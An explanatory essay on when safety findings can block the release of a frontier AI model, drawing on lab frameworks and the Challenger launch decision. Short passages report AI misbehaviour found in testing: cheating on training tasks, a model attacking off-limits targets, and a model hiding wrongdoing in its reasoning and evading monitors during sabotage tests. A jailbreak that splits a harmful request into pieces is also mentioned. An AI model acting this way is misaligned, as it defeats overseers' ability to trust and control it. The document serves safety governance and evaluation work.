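# Safety Review and the Decision to Release a Frontier AI Model: When Findings Can Block a Launch

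## From training to public release: where safety review takes place

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The companies that make such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, review the safety of each one by testing it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and checking the protections around it. They also decide whether to release the model outside the company, when, to whom and with what protections. The safety review and the release decision are separate, but the same company is responsible for both, and they often happen within the same few weeks.

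A safety finding is a result of testing or review that bears on whether a model is safe enough to release. How a company can respond depends heavily on when in the model's life the test takes place. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on a Monday, and on the Wednesday before, a tester gets it to write a working attack on a hospital's computer network by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. The company can postpone the launch and retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, keep it from some customers, or launch on the Monday and repair the fault afterwards. Three months earlier, retraining would have been far less disruptive because no customer was waiting. A month after the launch, the company can no longer postpone it.

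### What companies undertake to test for

Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests frontier models, covers twelve such policies. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its protections. OpenAI has two main ones, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

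The level a model reaches also determines when protections must be ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, the company must also do so during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse, a classifier (a separate program that screens for harmful requests and can block them), monitoring, or a limit on who gets access. Companies combine these measures. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, against a set of tricks for extracting forbidden cyber help. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later detection are meant to catch some of the other 8.5%. Residual risk is the risk that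 remains after the company has applied its safeguards, and it includes whatever would get past all of them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for managing risk in older industries. An organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, and reduces them until they are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, follows roughly this order. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, though the final determination also rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI commits to not deploying the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk.

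### Training and the first users

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text and other data. Before pretraining starts, there is no model to test, so reviewers can examine only the plan, including the data, the training method and the security of the computers. But every decision is still open, including whether to train the model at all. In late 2026, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January because it had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet first. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also assessing major new training techniques before adopting them, both for safety and for how easily people can monitor the resulting model.

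During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each test covers only one checkpoint, and customers may get a later one. A good result on the tested checkpoint may not hold for the released version.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The model can pick up bad habits here, such as cheating on tasks in ways the scoring misses. Reviewers can watch for these habits during the run, and what they find can change the model itself. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks warning flags for misbehaviour from one training step to the next and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify a run.

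Safety review can also pause training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study how the models behaved. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

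Companies run alignment tests during this period and repeat them later. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend when it has the chance to do otherwise. In one, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and planted off-limits targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, OpenAI combines fixed tests like this one with observation of real use and with AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

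A model's first real users are normally the company's own staff. This internal deployment, which also includes use by the company's systems, can begin well before a release, and some models are never released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. OpenAI keeps its frontier models off the live internet during training. Once a model is in internal use, however, employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

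A company can place a gate before internal deployment, which a model may pass only after it meets a stated condition or a named person or body approves it. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. After a finding at this gate, the company can withhold the model from staff, limit what they may connect it to, or send it back for more training. Internal use also supplies material for further tests. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

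### The last checks before release

Safety testing used to fall more clearly between training and release. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* reports that GPT-4 went through six months of testing after training, before its release in 2023. Developers now improve models more often and, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes, sometimes without a major new training run. There may therefore be no single finished model to hold back while testers examine it. In practice, a company concentrates its testing on a checkpoint close to the one it expects to release.

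Capability evaluations try to find out what a model could do at its most dangerous. Testers often switch safeguards off, because a refusal would hide the model's ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company has deliberately run models without cyber safeguards for evaluation. Even so, OpenAI treats a single measurement as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may later reveal more capability.

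The evaluation of Astra shows the steps. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also discovered and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra met the Critical threshold. Such a conclusion determines which safeguards the model needs and may limit who gets full access, but it does little to change what the model can do.

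In red teaming, people or automated systems attack the model and its safeguards as a hostile user would. Safeguard tests measure how well one protection holds, though the two overlap. Anthropic offers rewards to outsiders who find ways around its classifiers, and it compared its own automated attack system with the reward programmes it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the aim is an internal method that finds weaknesses at least as well as all the outside participants combined. Developers can often repair a weakness found at this stage without changing the model, by adjusting a classifier or adding a new one, but making and testing the repair still takes time.

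Outside organisations can test any of these subjects, and they can start earlier than the last weeks before release. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR is to examine alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is to analyse models while they are still in training.

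### Release and what follows it

A company can release a model in steps, and a safety finding made after one step can still delay the next. In a restricted release, the company gives the model to selected users or withholds some of its abilities. A general release opens it to the public or to all customers. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations and "in the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and developers. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two months later it released a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers only. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company planned to widen access within its approved programme over the following weeks.

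The company usually releases the model with a system card, a report on the testing it did and the safeguards it applied. The summary of Astra's card includes unfavorable results. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI published the card on launch day, so most people outside the company could read the findings only once the release was under way.

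Review continues after release. Companies watch for misuse with classifiers, automated detection and human investigators, and they can respond by closing accounts, tightening a filter, reducing access or withdrawing the model. For some risks, companies plan to do most of the review at this stage. OpenAI, for example, considers harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model for propaganda campaigns, better handled by monitoring after deployment than by testing before it.

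Under the same framework, OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether to revise its formal safety report. It considers a revision unnecessary if, for instance, the model's abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

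### One model, three timings

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to launch a model called Heron. Six weeks before the launch, the company's leaders decide whether to release it, and the company requires them to have the results of the capability evaluations before they decide.

| Time | What the company does | What it reviews | Timing of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week −24 | Starts pretraining | Data, training method, security | Before the decision |
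| Week −14 | Starts reinforcement learning | Warning flags on successive checkpoints | Before the decision |
| Week −10 | Opens Heron to its own staff | Alignment, as a condition of staff access | Before the decision |
| Weeks −9 to −7 | Picks a checkpoint close to the final one | Dangerous capabilities, and which safeguards they call for | Before the decision |
| **Week −6** | **Decides to release Heron and sets the date** | | |
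| Weeks −6 to 0 | Prepares the launch | Red teaming, tests of safeguards, outside testing | In parallel with launch preparation |
| Day −5 | Continues preparing | A tester finds the hospital attack | In parallel with launch preparation |
| Week 0 | Restricted release, with a system card | Monitoring of the first users | After the decision and the launch |
| Week 2 | General release | Monitoring of all users | After the decision and the launch |
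| Week 10 | Releases an update | Lighter tests of the new checkpoint, further monitoring | After the decision and the launch |

Sequential review is review that the company must finish before it decides whether to release the model. Parallel review runs during launch preparation, usually towards a date already set. Any test can be part of either. For example, Heron's company could have done its red teaming in week −8 and waited for the result before deciding, or left the capability evaluations until week −3.

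The hospital attack would be the same fault whenever the company discovered it, but the company would have fewer options later. In week −8, it could change the training and then choose a launch date. On day −5, its leaders could still reopen their decision, but the company would have to finish a repair within five days or delay the launch. In week 3, the model would already be in use, and the company could only limit further harm while it worked on a fix.

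A launch usually combines all three timings, as Astra's did. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that the model might have critical cyber abilities, and it delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September it judged those safeguards sufficient for release and said that Astra would be available soon, while a new wave of red teaming was still under way. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported that it had completed new rounds of automated red teaming. It launched the model with monitoring for misbehaviour on all outside use in which Astra operates tools.

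## What it takes for a finding to block a release

Suppose Heron's tester reports the hospital attack on Wednesday, and Heron does not launch the following Monday. The finding may have stopped the launch, or the company may have been short of computing power that week and would have waited anyway. A counterfactual test for telling these cases apart is whether, without the finding, the release would have gone ahead on the same terms, including the date, the customers and the safeguards.

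A blocking finding keeps a model from release until it is resolved. The tester's finding is blocking if the company would have launched Heron on the Monday but instead holds it back until the attack no longer works. If the company launches on the Monday with an extra filter, or only to vetted customers, the finding has changed the terms of the release. If the leaders read the tester's report and launch exactly as planned, the finding was advisory, because they were free to set it aside.

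Safety findings appear to have changed the terms on which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman et al., 2025) reports that the company had found increased risk in parts of the path to a biological weapon, among other problems. Anthropic released the model with added protections against theft and against universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. If those protections had not been ready, the same findings might have held the model back.

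A finding can also stop a launch by convincing the person in charge. Heron's chief executive reads the report, is alarmed and calls off the Monday launch. The finding has blocked this release, but a bolder chief executive could have launched. Such findings can be relied on to block releases only if they pass a stricter version of the test, which is whether the company would still have held the model if its leaders had wanted to launch anyway.

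### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the launch decision almost hour by hour. Engineers had given a warning in time to stop the launch, but it went ahead anyway.

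The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters under contract to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. On the afternoon of 27 January they learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch, and gas had got past a seal on that flight. In a telephone conference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

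Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall center, disputed the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled by the contractor's advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call for a private discussion that lasted half an hour. Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, a more senior manager then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers.

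At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission he had heard that the company did so because it had concluded that the effect of temperature was "inconclusive".

Inconclusive data could support a launch only because the burden of proof had moved. Whoever carries that burden loses when the evidence is too thin to settle the question. Normally, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready before a shuttle flight. But that evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. When other participants asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he had none, although he and a colleague had been trying since October to get better data on how the O-rings behaved.

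The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers had been looking for a proof that did not exist. Only one of the six booster joints failed the next morning, so the engineers could not have proved that cold joints always fail.

Those present disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Thiokol's most senior manager in the discussion said the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him. The Commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

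The burden of proof can also be too heavy for those who want to launch, because nobody can show that a launch is free of all risk. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, warned that it could not assure a safe flight with so much ice on the launch pad. NASA's engineers had calculated that the falling ice would miss the orbiter, and the launch went ahead. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and determined that the ice had not caused the accident, but it still criticised NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch. A workable rule has to specify who carries the burden and how much evidence is enough.

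When a tester reports that she cannot rule out a dangerous ability, a company that requires evidence of safety waits for more tests, while one that requires her to demonstrate the danger launches. A company can make doubt count against release by building a safety margin into its threshold. For example, if it considers a model too dangerous at a test score of 60, but its tests may read 10 points too low, it can set a margin of 10 and act at 50. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such margins because tests can miss abilities and people can get around safeguards. They find that companies often leave out these margins.

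### Five conditions for a finding to hold

A leader who is persuaded by a finding can stop a launch without any formal rules. The five conditions below matter when the leader wants to go ahead.

First, the finding has to arrive while the decision can still change. By Heron's week 3, after the general release, the company could only limit further harm. Thiokol's warning met this condition because NASA had asked everyone involved to report new problems before the launch and could still stop the countdown. A launch date can make a decision final in practice well before it is formally final.

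Second, someone must have set a criterion beforehand. Otherwise, people start arguing about whether a result matters when delaying the release would be most disruptive. Mulloy said NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, and he objected to creating one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. A few hours before the launch, an ice crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the lower part of one booster but did not report it, because no criterion covered surface temperatures.

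A criterion can get a problem to the right person even if it only requires discussion. At about 11.30 p.m., Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, on a call that rough seas were keeping the recovery ships away from the area where the boosters would land. A written criterion required them to discuss this, although it did not forbid a launch. Mulloy did not mention the O-ring problem, which he considered resolved at his own level.

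Capability thresholds can serve as criteria for blocking a release, and Newman and colleagues call them one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to refuse one. Ziosi and colleagues explain that some developers treat a threshold as a tripwire that leads to "do not release", while others use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. In the second case, crossing the threshold does not delay the launch if the company has those safeguards ready.

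Third, no release can go ahead without approval. Otherwise an unfinished test or a vague answer lets the launch go ahead. Aldrich recalled that Rockwell would not give an unqualified "go" because of the ice, but had not insisted that NASA stop. NASA carried on because Rockwell had not clearly objected. If NASA had needed a clear yes, Rockwell's answer would have stopped the countdown.

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR reviewed in December 2025 set conditions for halting deployment plans. Google DeepMind's policy blocks release by default once a model reaches one of its thresholds. The company releases the model only after an internal governance body finds its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, to be adequate.

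OpenAI's policy also bars the release of a High model by default, but its wording has changed. The older version, which METR quoted in March 2025, allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The later version requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Both involve judgment, since somebody has to assign the score, but the later version leaves more room to decide what is sufficient after the results are in, because it no longer fixes in advance which score is too high.

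Fourth, the person who can block a launch must not answer to the person who wants it. Because Hardy would not launch over Thiokol's objection, the company had something close to a veto that night, but within about two hours it yielded to NASA, a customer it depended on. The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a NASA safety representative to the conference, and that none sat on the team that managed the countdown.

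After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. This formal independence did not solve the problem. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, it told the investigation board (CAIB) that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. But the board found that shuttle safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. Safety reviewers also need the staff and standing to use their independence. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) lists cuts to the safety workforce, alongside the lack of independence, among the factors that the Rogers Commission had cited.

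Newman and colleagues raise a similar objection to Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025, a preview of the model passed Google's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, which the company sets below the threshold itself. Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues object that Google alone decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. Even if a company divides those tasks among different teams, they all work for the same leadership.

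Fifth, anyone who sets a finding aside has to record the decision and defend it. After finding damage to an O-ring seal in 1985, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on later flights. Mulloy, who was responsible for the constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him who approved the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, so he never had to defend the waivers. The Commission found no system that required all levels of management to consider them.

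A record can also hide a disagreement. Hardy asked for Thiokol's final recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed a page in favour of launching. The next morning William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, saw that page and considered the matter settled. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers almost unanimously opposed the launch. A useful record therefore contains the original finding, the name of whoever set it aside and their reasons, and it goes to someone who can hold that person to account. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some regulatory frameworks already require AI companies to explain why they are going ahead with a deployment.

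This condition allows overrides. Boisjoly himself told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. Testers can be wrong, and some findings concern small risks. If leaders have to explain an override to a board or a regulator, they can still overrule a mistaken finding, but they have a reason not to do so casually.

### Hard cases

Suppose the company postpones Heron by two weeks and uses the time to close off the hospital attack. If it would have waited longer had the repair failed, the finding blocked the release for those two weeks. If it would have launched after two weeks regardless, the finding only changed the date. The delay looks the same from outside in both cases, and it is hard to know which one happened unless the company wrote down a condition for ending the delay.

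Next, suppose the company withholds Heron both because of the attack and because the model costs more to run than customers will pay, and either reason would have been enough. The simple test then gives the strange result that neither reason blocked the release, since Heron would still have been withheld if only one were removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The solution is to ask whether the finding would have blocked the release if the cost problem had been solved.

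A safety finding and high running costs may together stop a launch that neither would have stopped alone. The finding then passes the simple test, since the company would have launched without it, but the costs were also necessary. If running costs later fall, outsiders can see whether the company launches with the fault. Until then they depend largely on the company's account, even for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI reportedly shelved in September 2026 after internal safety tests.

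In week −14, reviewers notice that Heron has learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the training team corrects it within days. The company has not yet decided to release Heron, so the finding changes the model without blocking a launch. This may be the best result a safety review can produce. The power to block could still have helped, if the team acted quickly because it knew a cheating model would fail at a later gate.

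In the last case, the company changes the threshold. It has promised not to release any model that scores above 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Heron scores 64, and the company raises the limit to 70. Neither the model nor the finding has changed, and the old limit would have blocked the release. The company has set aside a blocking finding, even if it calls the change a policy update.

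A developer that changes a limit after seeing a model's score might have a good reason, since the first limit could have been a mistake. Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, allows something similar. If a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario possible in a way that nothing else does, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it updates its framework and assesses the model again. Such a change is more credible when the reasons would convince someone who had not seen the model's score, the new limit also applies to later models, and the person who approves it has no stake in the launch.

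Thiokol's engineers had also proposed a limit after seeing the forecast, and Mulloy's complaint about their timing was fair. But a late change towards caution is less risky than a late change towards launching. If the engineers had been wrong, NASA would have delayed the launch unnecessarily, perhaps until April by Mulloy's estimate.

### Why a count of blocked releases misleads

The number of releases a company has blocked can be a misleading measure of its safety review. Suppose four companies each develop ten models.

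| Company | Models that develop a serious fault | What happens in review | Releases blocked | Models released with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Reviewers find all four faults just before launch, and leaders hold back one model | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | Reviewers find all four during training, and developers repair them | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | Reviewers look carefully and find nothing serious | 0 | 0 |
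| D | 4 | Reviewers miss all four | 0 | 4 |

Company A blocked the most releases and had the second-worst result. Companies B, C and D all had the same lower number of blocks, but B repaired its faults early, C had safe models, and D's review was useless. A high count is also ambiguous, since it could mean that reviewers have real power or that developers keep bringing them bad models.

A better measure would be how often a company launches while a serious finding is still open. By that measure A does badly, with three launches out of four. But D still looks as good as C, because D's reviewers never found anything serious for the company to override. Telling C and D apart would require a second set of tests by people independent of D's reviewers.

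Outsiders rarely have the figures for either measure, because companies largely choose which cases to disclose. If a company abandons a model before announcing it, the public may never learn that the model existed. A company may publicise a block to make itself look careful or its model look powerful, and keep quiet about a finding that its leaders set aside. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about how they decide to deploy models internally.

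Blocking a launch over one kind of problem is also little evidence that an organization would block one over another kind. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's last flight, NASA called off the launch because of high crosswinds. That would add to a count of NASA's blocked launches, but it was evidence only that the agency would stop for wind. By then Mulloy had waived the launch constraint on the O-rings six times.

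## Why review that runs alongside launch preparation can lose its force

Heron's leaders fix the launch date in week −6, and most of the red teaming comes after that. While the testers gather evidence, their colleagues make commitments that depend on the date, such as promising customers access, reserving computing capacity and booking a stage for the announcement. A tester who finds a serious fault on day −5 may have the same evidence she would have had in week −8, but her company now has more to lose by acting on it.

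### What a promised date does to an alarm

A launch date can make a good test useless. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one model in ten has a serious fault when it reaches the test. The test raises an alarm for 80% of the faulty models and, by mistake, for 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones set off the alarm. An alarm therefore means a real fault in 80 cases out of 125, or 64%.

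Releasing a faulty model does 100 units of harm, and a delay gives the company time to remove the fault. After an alarm, the expected harm of launching on time is 64 units. If the delay costs 20 units, waiting saves the company 44 on average. Alarms occur for 12.5% of models, so the test is worth 0.125 × 44 = 5.5 units per model. Without an alarm, the chance of a fault is only about 2%, so the company launches.

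Now suppose the company has already announced a date and promised the model to customers, which raises the cost of delay to 80. The testers do the same work and get the same alarm, but 64 is less than 80, so the company launches. It would also have launched without the test, so the test is now worth nothing.

The alarm can also fail to stop a launch because the company ignores harm to outsiders. Suppose the loss from delay is only 20, but the company counts just 25 of the 100 units of harm because the rest would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. By its own reckoning, launching after an alarm has an expected harm of 0.64 × 25 = 16, which is less than 20, so it launches.

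| Situation | Harm the company counts | Expected harm after an alarm, as the company counts it | Cost of delay | Decision after an alarm | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments yet | 100 | 64 | 20 | Delay | 5.5 |
| Date promised | 100 | 64 | 80 | Launch | 0 |
| Most harm falls on others | 25 | 16 | 20 | Launch | 0 |

In each row, the alarm blocks the release only if the chance of a fault times the harm the company counts exceeds the cost of delay. Timing and incentives are therefore separate causes that need separate remedies. Testing before the announcement brings the cost of delay back down to 20, but the alarm still doesn't block the release if the company counts only 25 of the harm. Nor would it block the release under a law that made the company pay for all 100, if delay already cost 80.

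If delay does cause a loss of 80, launching has the smaller expected loss on the day of the decision. The company's mistake came earlier, when it gave up 5.5 in value by announcing a date before the test. An early announcement might bring in more than 5.5, but the company would receive those gains, while other people would bear much of the harm.

Pressure to launch can come from a company's financing plans as well as its customers. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters, described in September 2026 how each new ability can help an AI company justify its next funding round, its next investment in computing or a stock market listing. Anthropic was then preparing for a listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and OpenAI needed money for computing power. A delay that upsets such plans could cost a company far more than customers' impatience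 would.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the implications of releasing the newest models fear that executives will choose profits over safety. These sources are anonymous and their fear is about future decisions, so their accounts are weak evidence that money has already overridden a finding. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

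### Testing in the time that is left

A fixed launch date can also make testing worse. If training finishes two weeks late and the date doesn't move, testing loses those two weeks because it comes last.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an old case by this field's standards, but it is unusually well documented. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol to meet it. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited its staff to a party to celebrate the model before the testing began. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process," objecting that nobody knew at that point whether the model was safe.

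A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, though he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners. She said it had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. In the month of the launch, OpenAI had listed pre-release testing first among ten safety practices, and it says it followed that practice.

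Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post did not report that leaders had set aside any dangerous finding. The case is stronger evidence that there would have been little time to deal with one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which studies the test results and advises the leaders, was warned that its time for analysis would be limited. Even when testers finish on schedule, the people who interpret the results may have to rush.

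In the invented example, suppose a rushed test catches only 40% of faulty models instead of 80%, with the same rate of false alarms. An alarm then means a 47% chance of a fault, down from 64%. With a delay cost of 20, the company still waits after an alarm, but the test is worth only 2.3 units instead of 5.5. Out of 1,000 models, the test now misses 60 faulty ones instead of 20. The alarm is also easier to dismiss, since any delay cost above 47 outweighs it.

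More time would also let the testers check an alarm with a second test. If that test is just as accurate, makes unrelated mistakes and also raises an alarm, the chance of a fault rises to about 97%. The expected harm of launching is then 97, which exceeds 80, so the finding would block the release even after the company had promised a date. On day −5, the testers may have time for only one test. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch. They had a serious concern but could not get the data to support it.

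Testing at OpenAI seems to have remained short after GPT-4o. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was giving testers just days with new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless" and thought more powerful models called for more caution. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

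The Financial Times also reported a gap in OpenAI's testing. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can fine-tune it (train it further on specialised material), which takes custom datasets and outside experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done such testing only on older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for instance, said GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no results for newer models. Tests that need this much preparation are likely to be among the first dropped when time is short.

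OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, as quoted by Outsource Accelerator. This reply has some merit, because a program can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took people weeks. The six months spent testing GPT-4 also included time to learn how to test a new kind of system. But automation mainly speeds up tests that someone has already designed. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, which briefly summarizes the Financial Times report, mentions that some of GPT-4's dangers took two months to discover. If that is right, a few days of testing could miss similar dangers in a newer model, unless the automated tests already cover them.

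For 2026, there is more public evidence about the rules for testing than about how long testing takes. OpenAI wrote in November that a model must pass a safety review to advance to each new stage, and that the company had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases, which could mean longer tests, stricter standards or both. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient 25 days after announcing that the model might have critical cyber abilities, but it spent much of that time strengthening the safeguards.

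People who do the work still complain of haste. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, relaying a Financial Times report of September 2026, describes stress and burnout among staff at the largest AI companies and tight schedules for testing unreleased models at the British government's testing institute. David Robinson, who had overseen the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 launches, resigned in October. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes at length from an essay in which Robinson argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "careful, time-consuming planning". The essay criticises OpenAI's safety culture as a whole rather than the length of any one test.

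### Testing one version and shipping another

To finish before the launch date, testers often have to test a checkpoint while training continues. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated", according to Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI said its checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

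Even a small difference between the versions can weaken a finding. A developer who wants to launch can argue that the latest training has probably removed the fault, and the testers may not have time to check. If there is a 30% chance that the developer is right, the 64% chance of a fault after an alarm falls to about 45%. Later training can also add abilities that the tested checkpoint lacked, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the European code of practice gives this as one reason for a safety margin. A company that uses such a margin can tolerate some difference between the versions if it stops training well short of the threshold.

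In April 2024, knowing that time would be tight for GPT-4o, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed on a fallback with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. That would have let a finding block the newest version without cancelling the launch. In the invented example, if the older version is safe and its lower quality means a loss of only 30 units for the company, an alarm blocks the newer version even when a delay would mean a loss of 80. The plan works only if the older version is good enough to launch and the results arrive in time to make the switch.

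Late findings also limit which repairs a company can make. Ziosi and colleagues describe a ranking of protective measures from older safety-critical industries. Changes to the product itself come first because they are likely to keep working. Guards and protective devices rank lower because they can fail or people can get around them, and instructions come last because users may not follow them. Retraining Heron to stop helping with the hospital attack would change the product itself, but on day −5 the company only has time to add a filter, which is a guard.

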